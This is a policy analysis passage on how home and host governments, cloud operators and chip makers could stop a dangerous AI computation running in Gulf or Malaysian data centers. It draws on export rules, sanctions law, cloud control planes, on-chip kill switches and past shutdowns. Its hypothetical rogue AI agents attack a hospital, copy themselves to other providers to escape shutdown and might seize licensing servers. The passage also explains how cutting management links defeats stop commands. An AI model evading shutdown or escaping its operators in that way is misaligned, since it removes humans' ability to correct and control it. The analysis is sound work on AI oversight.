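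This criticism is more convincing about the loss of information than about the loss of power to stop a program. No known licence for the UAE let Washington shut anything down, so the July rule does not seem to have removed that power. But American officials could have learned from reports required under a licence where the chips were and who was using them. During an emergency, they may now have to ask G42 or the Emirati government for that information. An export control officer who checks shipments is unlikely to know which customer is running a program on which rack.

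BIS kept more influence over G42 than the article's phrase "near-unfettered access" suggests. The April deadline lets BIS make requests before it renews the approval, and a tested shutdown procedure would be a reasonable one. The UAE might accept such a procedure more readily than a sale of G42, since the company would remain Emirati-owned. Nothing public suggests that either government has proposed the procedure.

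### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have also restricted what data centers do with some chips after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips that an exporter knows will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or one of about 20 other countries under American arms restrictions. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. TechCrunch put that at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

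The rule can also apply to chips already running. If a data center starts providing that much computing to a Chinese company, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this includes operators that had no part in importing the chips. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside the export regulations.

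The requirement has no exception for American operators. It is also in part 744, whose controls still apply to the companies BIS approved in July, so G42 would need a licence to rent that much computing to a Chinese customer. This addresses much of the concern about Chinese remote access that Just Security raised four months earlier. The approvals remain because the November rule keeps an exemption for preapproved entities in the UAE, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

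Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions". BIS did not claim the power to disconnect them. An operator that planned to buy more American chips would probably drop the customer, while one that had enough chips could wait to see whether BIS acted.

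The French hospital case shows that the rule has little to do with danger. If the 2,000 rented chips were H100s and the customer was a Chinese company, the rental would be more than twice the limit, and an operator without a licence would have to stop providing that much computing. If the customer was Emirati or French and was not acting for a Chinese client, the rule would not apply, even though the same agents could do the same damage. Even with a Chinese customer, the agents could carry on if the operator got a licence or reduced the rental to 700 chips.

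The rule might still help investigators identify the customer. Exporters must obtain information about how a foreign data center checks its customers, including for Chinese ownership. If the data center does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. A data center that wants American chips therefore has a strong reason to keep good customer records. The host government or the operator could use those records to identify whose program was causing the harm.

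BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over remote access, but the bill has not become law. A company could argue in court that Congress let BIS regulate the export of chips but not the sale of computing time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also calls some of the agency's claims about past rentals contestable. The rule is in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

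### Malaysia's permits and trade agreement

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through the country, to get a permit from the trade ministry and notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule lets customs officers hold chips at the port of Klang, but it gives them no power over a program running in Johor. It helps only indirectly in an emergency, because officials are more likely to find a cluster where the records place it if fewer chips leave the country illegally.

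The trade agreement that Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed on 26 October 2025 goes further on paper. Malaysia agreed to cooperate in regulating trade in sensitive technology, align with American export controls and ensure that its companies do not undermine them. Washington could cite these terms if it wanted Malaysia to act against an operator that broke the November rule. The agreement has no clause on stopping a computation, and if Malaysia refused to act, the result would be a trade dispute.

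These terms may not bind Malaysia. The agreement was to take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under the emergency law he had used, which removed much of Malaysia's reason for making concessions. The agreement's status is unclear, so an official who needed Malaysian help quickly would do better to rely on Malaysia's own statutes.

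The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. BIS also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips.

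A Malaysian company will therefore need a licence for chips that Microsoft can receive without one. BIS could attach conditions to the Malaysian company's licence, including a shutdown procedure, but it would depend on the company to carry them out. If the exemption leads American companies to build a larger share of Malaysia's new capacity, they will run the control plane for more of the machines there. BIS presented the rule as a measure against diversion and Chinese access, so any increase in American control would be a side effect.

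Malaysian officials may also soon know more about these sites. In November 2026, the country's trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. When the requirement will begin and how detailed the reports will be are unclear. If the reports list chips by building, the communications ministry and Tenaga Nasional could work out which site a shutdown order should cover, though they would still need the operator to identify the program.

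## What operators, home governments and chip makers can cut off from afar

Export rules mostly affect future chip shipments, but an operator can stop a program that is already running. Staff at an American cloud company could stop a customer's program in Johor or Abu Dhabi from Seattle. The US government cannot do this itself, so it has to work through the company.

### How an operator stops a customer's program

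Amazon Web Services divides its cloud services into two parts, according to its *Control planes and data planes*. The control plane creates, changes and deletes resources, and the data plane does the customer's work. When a customer rents a virtual machine (a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer), the control plane finds a server with room for it, attaches a disk and a network connection, and issues credentials. The machine then runs in the data plane. To stop it, someone with permission sends a request to the control plane, which instructs the server to shut down the virtual machine and release its chips. If the customer has rented whole servers, the operator can usually power them off through a small management processor in each one.

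Stopping an AI system that resists takes more care. If the cloud company in the French hospital case decided to act, its security staff would first match the network addresses and attack times in the French evidence to a customer's account. They would disable the account's credentials before shutting down the machines, because agents with working credentials could rent replacements in the meantime. Then they would stop the machines but keep the disks, so that investigators could later see what the agents had done. They would also have to search for other accounts the agents might have opened with the customer's money.

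Microsoft can do much of this in one step on Azure, its cloud, by disabling a customer's subscription. This releases the virtual machines, makes the storage read-only and turns off other services, according to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*. The subscription can stay disabled for up to 90 days before Microsoft permanently deletes it, so a customer shut down by mistake loses time but not data. Microsoft does not seem to publish how quickly the machines stop. When customers cancel a subscription themselves, the change can take up to ten minutes to appear on their screens, according to Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*.

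Operators seldom need a court order to cut off a customer. Under its standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS may suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party, which would include a French hospital. AWS may also end the contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". That phrase is broad enough to cover an informal request from Paris or Abu Dhabi as well as an order from Washington. AWS accepts no liability for the lost service and owes no service credits for the suspension. A company that rents a whole cluster has probably negotiated its own terms, which may give the operator less freedom.

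When an operator loses its connection to a data center, it loses remote control of the machines, but customers' programs keep running. AWS's virtual machines are designed to stay on, and even restart after a reboot, without the control plane that manages them, according to AWS's *Static stability*. During an October 2025 outage in AWS's northern Virginia region, existing machines remained available while customers had trouble with management functions, according to BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape*. Runpod, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, also had trouble during that outage. Its *Building for resilience* describes the same separation between customers' computing and the control plane as a way to keep customers' work safe.

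Outposts, racks that AWS manages on a customer's premises, are the clearest example of how losing a network link affects a shutdown. If a rack loses its link to AWS, its machines keep running and people on the local network can still use them, but remote commands to stop them fail, according to AWS's *Thinking in terms of failure modes*. Since November 2024, some of these machines have also been able to restart by themselves after a power failure while the link is still down, according to AWS's *Announcing static stability for Amazon EC2 instances backed by EC2 instance store*. A host government might therefore only have to block the management link to defeat a stop command. If it wanted to end the computation, it could not rely on a short power cut, and its technicians would have to keep the power off until someone had disabled the program.

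An AI cluster may be less robust than a few racks of ordinary servers. Training a large model connects thousands of chips, and the failure of one server can halt the whole run until scheduling software restarts it. If that software runs in another country, blocking the connection to it might stop the training within hours. Agents that each need only a few chips would be much less affected.

A chip supplier normally has no system for remotely controlling chips it has sold. Nvidia, for example, could not stop a program on chips that Humain owns and runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cut-offs by cloud providers as usable today but notes that they cannot reach computers on a customer's own premises. A company that only rents out space might be able to cut a hall's power remotely by opening its breakers through the building-management system, but it could not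 disable the customer's credentials elsewhere.

### What Washington can order a company to do

No American statute seems to give an agency a general power to order a cloud company to stop a dangerous computation, so officials would have to adapt laws written for sanctions, exports and criminal evidence.

The broadest of the relevant US laws is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and prohibit dealings in it. The Treasury usually does this by putting people and companies on a sanctions list, which bars Americans from doing business with them. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs President Trump had imposed under the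 Act, but it did not change the power to block property and transactions.

Most US sanctions programs bind American companies and their foreign branches but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. A cloud company that runs its Gulf data center through a local subsidiary could therefore argue that the subsidiary can keep serving a sanctioned customer. That argument would be weak if engineers in Seattle kept the service running, because the law binds them directly and generally forbids Americans to help with a deal they could not make themselves.

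Sanctions are poorly suited to a rogue AI. In the hospital case, the Treasury could list the company that rented the 2,000 chips, and the American operator would have to drop it as a customer. But the Treasury could not list the agents, because they are neither people nor companies. If the customer were American, the foreign interest that the Act requires might be missing, unless government lawyers could find one in the landlord's building or the customer's contract. The Act also lets the president "direct and compel" the use of property in which foreigners have an interest. A president might read this as permission to order a shutdown directly, but none seems to have tried.

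Once the president has declared an emergency, a sanctions listing can take effect on the day the Treasury publishes it. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors have kept it in force, so officials might not need a new declaration for agents attacking American hospitals from a data center abroad. President Trump used the same emergency in January 2021 to address cloud computing more directly. His order told the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and that would let the department restrict or forbid accounts used for cyberattacks. The department proposed rules in January 2024 but does not appear to have finished them.

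Export law gives the US government even less control over a running program, since BIS has not claimed the power to disconnect anyone. The Remote Access Security Act would give the agency's new restrictions on rented computing a firmer legal basis by extending export controls to remote use of controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would let BIS require a licence for customers it considers risky to use the chips over the internet. An operator that served such a customer without a licence would break the law, but the bill contains no emergency procedure for stopping an approved customer's program that has become dangerous.

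The CLOUD Act is about data, though politicians and journalists often cite it as evidence that Washington controls American clouds abroad. It grew out of a warrant that a federal magistrate in New York issued in December 2013 for a customer's e-mails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not extend to Ireland. Congress passed the Act in March 2018 while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then dismissed the case as moot. A provider under American jurisdiction must now preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data are stored.

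The CLOUD Act doesn't let a judge order a company to stop a machine. An American prosecutor with a warrant could use it to obtain the hospital attackers' account records and files from the Gulf and learn who had started the agents, while the agents kept running. Congress could model a shutdown law on the Act by applying the same test of control to machines, requiring an American company to stop a dangerous program on any computer it manages, in any country.

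### When the host forbids what the home state orders

Companies have faced conflicting orders from home and host governments before. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to delay a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe by forbidding foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for it. The French government ordered Dresser France, which belonged to a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had contracted to supply. Dresser France shipped them, and the US government barred it from receiving American exports. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November after a quarrel with several allies.

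The US Treasury once told Fruehauf, a Detroit manufacturer, to make its French subsidiary cancel a contract for truck trailers bound for China. The French directors sued, and in 1965 a French court put a temporary administrator in charge of the subsidiary so that it could complete the order.

A host government could appoint an administrator to run a cloud company's local subsidiary in the same way. Fruehauf's administrator could build trailers with only the factory and its workers, but many of a data center's credentials, and the engineers who knew how to use them, would be in the United States. If the administrator told local technicians to disconnect the management link, the machines would probably keep running, but the parent company could have stopped the program before he arrived. In an emergency, the outcome might depend less on which government had the better legal claim than on whether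 the parent company sent the stop command before the technicians disconnected the link.

American judges do not automatically excuse a company from obeying an order just because foreign law forbids it to comply. In disputes over documents held abroad, they weigh both governments' interests, the importance of the request and the penalties the company would face. They are more lenient towards a company that has tried in good faith to obey. No court seems to have applied this approach to an order to stop a computation.

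### Three cutoffs by Microsoft

Pressure in a customer's own country can quickly reverse a cutoff, as happened after Microsoft withdrew services from the Indian oil company Nayara Energy in 2025. Nayara owns about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. On 18 July the European Union imposed sanctions on it, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13 percent of its shares, as WorldECR (2025) reports. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's e-mail, Teams messaging and other products, although no Indian or American order is known to have required this. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that it had lost access to its own data and to tools it had fully paid for.

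Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored full access at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). Rediff also dates the cutoff to 28 July, but that would have left Nayara only hours to prepare its petition, so the services may have stopped earlier. The court recorded that the immediate complaint was resolved and left Nayara free to return to court. Microsoft confirmed the restoration and said it was in discussions with the European Union, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

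The judges never had to decide whether Microsoft had broken its contract. If an American company shut down a customer's AI cluster, the customer could file a similar petition in the host country, where the company would again have offices, staff and revenue to protect. But a binding order from Washington would make it harder for the company to give way than it was for Microsoft, which Nayara accused of acting on its own reading of European law. Microsoft's cutoff also affected only office software and data. Nayara reduced output at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes that to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

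American sanctions led to a much narrower loss of service at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump authorised the sanctions in February 2025, and they covered the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed that a sanctioned official had been disconnected, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft's ICC blockade*. But Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole, and that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to the "disconnection".

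Who disconnected Khan is still disputed. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that the ICC had made the decision. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The exact date of the disconnection is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how long after the sanctions it happened. No restoration of the account appears to have been reported.

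One person in the Netherlands lost his email account because of an American sanction, without any order from a Dutch authority, regardless of who disabled it. The cutoff was limited to one account, and sanctions lawyers could target the customer behind a rogue AI in the same way. But this was only a mailbox, which the ICC's own administrators could have turned off. Shutting down an AI cluster with thousands of machines and stolen credentials would require more from the operator.

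The third case came closest to the shutdown of an AI system because it involved cloud storage and AI services. No government is known to have ordered the cutoff. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's subscriptions, covering specified storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in a message published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, and does not appear to have restored the disabled services.

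Smith wrote that Microsoft's investigators never looked at the customer's content and relied on the company's financial statements, internal documents and messages. These records showed that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. He thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. An operator faced with a rogue AI would have much the same problem. It can see how many chips a customer is using and how much traffic leaves them, but it may need an outside victim to tell it what the program is doing.

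The seven weeks also gave the customer time to leave. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. A rogue AI that learned of a review could copy itself to another provider much faster, so an operator would have to suspend service first and investigate afterwards. AWS's contract allows that, but Microsoft investigated first when its customer was the defence ministry of a friendly country. Microsoft also discussed the decision with the ministry, which is not known to have tried to keep the services running by technical means.

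### Clouds built to survive a cutoff

Many governments see the power behind these cutoffs as a threat. At the hearing where Milward testified, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee asked whether the White House, having used tariffs as a weapon, might also suspend cloud services. A month earlier, Trump had threatened tariffs on European allies over Greenland. Milward answered that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that bought one of its main exports, and that Microsoft had promised to defend government customers in American courts. Charlie Maynard, an MP who raised the Khan case, replied that Washington still had "a much bigger stick" over Microsoft than anyone else.

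Maynard's concern is reasonable even if Washington never uses this power. The command that stops a rogue AI could also shut down a hospital's patient records or a tax office, and engineers cannot limit a remote switch to justified uses. Countries that depend on one foreign company for both also have little time to find an alternative during a dispute. The ICC acted on a similar concern in 2025, when it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

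American companies have responded with "sovereign clouds", which are supposed to remain under local control. AWS opened one in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. EU residents run it through German companies, and AWS says the cloud can keep operating if it loses contact with the rest of the world. In France, the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini set up a joint company, Bleu, to run Microsoft's cloud software in their own data centers. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would make public bodies assess the sovereignty risks of the clouds they use, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*.

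Bleu moves control away from the American provider more than AWS's German design does, because the people with administrator credentials work for French companies. Washington could order Microsoft to withhold software updates from Bleu, but Microsoft could not simply log in and cut off a customer. AWS's German companies still belong to Amazon, so an American court could order Amazon to instruct them, and their managers would then have to choose between obeying their owner and obeying European law. In June 2025, French senators asked Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

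Little public evidence shows how long a sovereign cloud could run by itself. The 2025 AWS outage showed that machines can keep running for hours without normal management. Milward told the MPs that Azure Local, which runs on a customer's own premises, can operate disconnected "over a period of time" for some types of work. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a whole sovereign cloud was cut off from its American supplier for months. Over that time, administrators would need new security fixes, replacements for expired certificates and spare parts for broken servers. Microsoft has offered to keep a copy of its source code in a Swiss vault, but a Dutch critic quoted by NL Times asked what use that would be to a customer. The code would help only if engineers in Europe could build it, test it and keep it secure.

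*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system and act on it. A sovereign cloud that works as advertised moves operational sovereignty to the host country. The local operator can still use the control plane to stop a rogue AI, but a foreign government would have to persuade a French or German company, or its government, instead of giving an order to Amazon. Gulf governments that copied these designs would weaken Washington's quickest means of stopping a program on their territory. Like the Europeans, they would reduce their exposure to American politics, but leave fewer people able to act if local managers would not.

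### Location checks and off-switches in the chips

A switch inside the chip could work even where an American company has no control plane. The simplest proposal only establishes where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, because a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key.

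The technology for such a location check is close to ready. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, and notes that Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software and demonstrated it privately. Customers would choose whether to install it, so a smuggler could decline. A location check also can't stop a chip from computing, but investigators could use one to learn whether the chips they were looking for were still in the data center where export records placed them.

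Remote disabling is much further off. One design would put thousands of small circuits on each chip, each of which would block an essential function unless it regularly received a signed licence. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance once its licence expired. Ansari says such off-switches need research and development. He cites estimates that chip makers would take 18 months to four years to develop comparable on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough to matter. Nobody appears to have shown a working off-switch of this kind on a large AI cluster, and the chips now going into Gulf data centers would not have one.

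Such a chip would reverse the effect of a broken connection. Today, a host can keep the computation running by blocking the operator's link. With expiring licences, the same block would eventually stop the computation, because the chips could not renew their licences. A one-hour licence would allow a fast shutdown, but a cable fault lasting an afternoon would then stop every hospital and bank on the cluster. A 30-day licence would make those customers safer from outages, but a rogue AI might have a month left to run.

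Nvidia opposes any built-in off-switch. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit a permanent remote control, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a government backdoor, in which researchers found weaknesses. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls. The argument about hackers is serious, particularly if the attacker is a rogue AI, which might seize the licensing server and disable its opponents' chips. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to make the argument, because China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspicions that its H20 chips contained tracking and remote-shutdown functions.

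The political objection may be harder to answer than the technical one. Ansari expects many states to reject an arrangement that lets one country disable their chips, and rates remote disabling as politically speculative. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before a chip stops working, but no one has worked out in detail how they would share the keys or what would happen if one of them failed to respond. Sharing that decision would be better for the UAE or Malaysia than leaving it to Washington alone, but it would also slow a shutdown.

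Congress has considered requiring only location checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. The bill does not appear to have become law. If it passed, the department would learn that a chip had moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but it would still need someone in Shenzhen to turn the chip off.

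## What happened when power and networks were cut on a state's own soil

On 1 March 2026, firefighters in the UAE shut down an Amazon data center by turning off its power supply and generators while they fought a fire there, according to updates on AWS's public status page (AWS, 2026). Objects had hit the building at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started the fire. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day before, and Iran was firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American troops.

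The firefighters did what a host government would have to do to stop a program by force, though they had no interest in what the servers were running. Other governments have deliberately shut down computers, mostly bitcoin-mining machines, and those cases give better evidence of what owners do after a cutoff.

### Amazon's outages in the UAE and Bahrain

The site seems to have lost power within an hour of the strike. Amazon first reported trouble at 4:51 p.m. and mentioned a power problem in one availability zone at 5:19. The exact interval is uncertain because a later status page entry dates the power cut to about 4 p.m., before the reported time of the strike. At 9:41 p.m. Amazon was still waiting for permission to restore power and expected to need several hours to reconnect the zone.

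The next morning, a second UAE zone and a zone in Bahrain lost power. Amazon then confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE data centers directly and that another strike had landed close to one in Bahrain. It expected repairs to buildings, cooling systems and power equipment to take at least a day. In April a second Bahraini zone failed, which put the whole Bahrain region out of service. On 30 April, Amazon told customers in both countries that restoring normal operations would take several months.

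On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. In mid-November, its status page had no later notice for either country.

The fire service's order probably explains only the first hours of this outage. Fire, water and structural damage are much more likely than the power cut to have caused the data loss, because disks keep their data without electricity. Customers in Bahrain also lost data, although AWS mentions no ordered power cut there. Outsiders can't tell how long the order kept the machines off, because Amazon never announced when it received permission to restore the power.

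The drones themselves may have disabled few servers. *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (Centrum.cz, 2026), a Czech article relaying Business Insider's reporting on an internal AWS document, lists 14 racks out of service and 5 more affected in a Dubai building that took a direct hit. If that count is complete, the loss of power and cooling stopped most of the machines there.

The case confirms that local authorities can shut off a site's generators as well as its grid supply. Amazon also accepted that it needed their permission to restart. But Amazon had no reason to keep servers running in a burning building. An operator that wanted to keep a system running might lock the generator room, and firefighters would then need the police to get in.

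The blackout also disrupted the tools for managing machines remotely. After the second UAE zone failed, customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, and Amazon's web console and command-line tools stopped working properly. Existing machines in the third zone kept running. So if a government cut power to two of three sites before the operator had sent its stop commands, the operator might find it harder to stop a program at the third.

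### Where Amazon's customers went

Amazon reported that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions by September. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz. In Bahrain, most customers moved out after the first zone was damaged in March and before the second failed in April, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

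Christian (2026) points out in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that many banks, health-care providers and government agencies must by law keep their data in the country, so they could not switch to data centers abroad and had to wait for local repairs. Such laws would not stop a rogue AI from moving. If it had working credentials and a copy of its files in another region, it could restart there while technicians were still shutting down the first site.

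Amazon helped its customers move by urging them to leave and rerouting traffic away from the damaged zones. With a rogue AI, it would presumably close the customer's accounts in every region instead. The proportion of customers who moved therefore doesn't reliably predict how often a rogue system would escape, but it shows that losing one building matters little to a program with a backup elsewhere.

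These were also general cloud data centers, which ran banking systems, payment services and delivery apps. Such customers often keep backups. A training run that uses tens of thousands of linked chips could be moved to far fewer places. Even ordinary customers had trouble finding available machines on the first day, when Amazon warned of delays in the undamaged UAE zones because so many people were trying to move there.

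### Spreading out the Abu Dhabi campus

The strikes also led to the plan to break up the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Four of the six people who spoke to Reuters said the campus, originally a single site of 10 square miles, would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. In April, Iran's armed forces had released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map that purported to show its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

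Besides the underground halls, officials are considering air defences and jamming equipment. They may put the most sensitive systems, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The plan was not yet final in late October, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), although construction across the Gulf had generally continued.

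A shutdown order might then have to go to more than one electricity company, because the mountains Reuters mentions are in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, where a federal company, Etihad Water and Electricity, supplies the power. If fast private links connected the sites, a program might also move between them during the shutdown, so crews would have to cut off all the sites at nearly the same time.

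Splitting the 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites would make a shutdown easier if officials knew which site housed the dangerous program. The grid company could disconnect that site and lose only 500 megawatts of load, while government services at the other nine stayed online. This would strain the grid less than switching off the whole campus, and ministers might be more willing to approve it.

Foreign investigators may have trouble finding the right building, though the local electricity company would know where it delivers the power. Oracle is adding data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but is reluctant to reveal where they all are because attackers might use the information, executive Cormac Watters told The National (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

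Watters added that customers now ask who has the "big kill switch". They also want to be able to move a sovereign cloud to another country if someone attacks the data center, which Oracle says is already possible. Moving the cloud could also let a customer's program keep running after a lawful power cut.

### China's crackdown on bitcoin mining

In 2021, China carried out the largest deliberate shutdown of computers on record, against bitcoin miners. A mining machine makes rapid guesses at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and its owner earns bitcoin for a correct one. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Researchers can estimate the world's total hashrate from how often miners find an answer. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance divides that total among countries using location data from mining pools, groups of miners who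 combine their machines and share the earnings.

In May 2021, a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and provincial governments carried it out. In June, officials in Sichuan gave electricity companies a few days to cut off 26 suspected mining sites. A blanket ban followed only in September, according to Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner*.

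Capacity fell within weeks. China had 70.9 exahashes per second in May, or 44 percent of the world total, according to Cambridge figures in DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021). In June the world total fell by 38 percent, as Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reports. It reached its low on 27 June, about five weeks after the committee's announcement. If miners in other countries kept their machines on, the Chinese shutdown accounts for the whole fall:

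38 ÷ 44 = 0.86

So about 86 percent of China's capacity stopped, at least for a while. The ban was only one reason for China's longer decline, since its share of the world total had already fallen from more than 75 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to Fortune (2021).

During July and August, the world total rose by 20 percent from its reduced level, recovering about a third of the loss. Rauchs takes this as a sign that owners had redeployed some of the stopped Chinese machines overseas. The share redeployed in those two months was probably less than a third, because the rebound also includes new machines and any that miners had secretly restarted in China.

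The United States gained the most mining capacity, rising from 26 to 43 exahashes per second between June and August. An estimated 87,849 machines went to Kazakhstan, according to TechSpot's *Bitcoin's global hashrate tumbles after Kazakhstan shuts off country's internet*. If each made 100 trillion guesses per second, about the rate of a top machine at the time, together they had an eighth of China's earlier capacity. By late December, the world total had almost returned to its pre-ban level.

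Many miners also worked in secret. The pools reported no mining in China in July or August, but in September they reported 30.47 exahashes per second there, or 43 percent of the May level. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that miners probably could not have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. It suggests that many had never stopped and had used foreign proxy servers to hide their location, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones.

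The Cambridge explanation fits other oddities in the data. Ireland and Germany, for example, together had 9 percent of the world's reported capacity in August, though Rauchs found little or no evidence that mining was growing there. But the size of the drop in June implies that most Chinese machines did stop at first, so many of the hidden ones must have restarted during the summer.

By January 2022, China had 21 percent of a much larger world total of mining capacity. Its share was about 40 exahashes per second, more than half of what it had before the crackdown. The miners had spread out over many small sites and often used electricity from outside the public grid. This made them harder to shut down than a warehouse full of machines on the grid, because a power company can't disconnect a site it doesn't supply.

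### Kazakhstan's network and power cuts

An internet shutdown in Kazakhstan in January 2022 stopped many of the country's cryptocurrency miners as a side effect. The country went offline shortly after 4:30 p.m. local time on 5 January, amid mass protests over energy prices and against the government, according to Cloudflare (2022). The shutdown was still in place two days later, apart from short breaks around the president's public announcements. Alan Dordzhiev, who led the country's mining association, told ForkLog (2022) that mining farms throughout the country had shut down.

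Bitcoin's global hashrate fell within a day. Estimates of the drop range from 11 percent, in CoinDesk's *Major Mining Pools’ Bitcoin Hashrate Nears Recovery* (2022), to 14 percent, in Reuters' *Kazakhstan crackdown has outsize effect on bitcoin mining* (2022). Kazakhstan's average share that January was 13 percent, so most of its machines must have stopped. A more exact figure would be misleading because daily estimates depend partly on miners' luck.

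The miners had no time to move, and most no longer needed to once the internet began to return. By 10 January, the authorities had partially restored it, and the shortfall at the large pools had narrowed to 2.2 percent. The shutdown had also cut off families, businesses and news outlets, so using a national internet blackout to stop one group of computers does a great deal of harm to other people.

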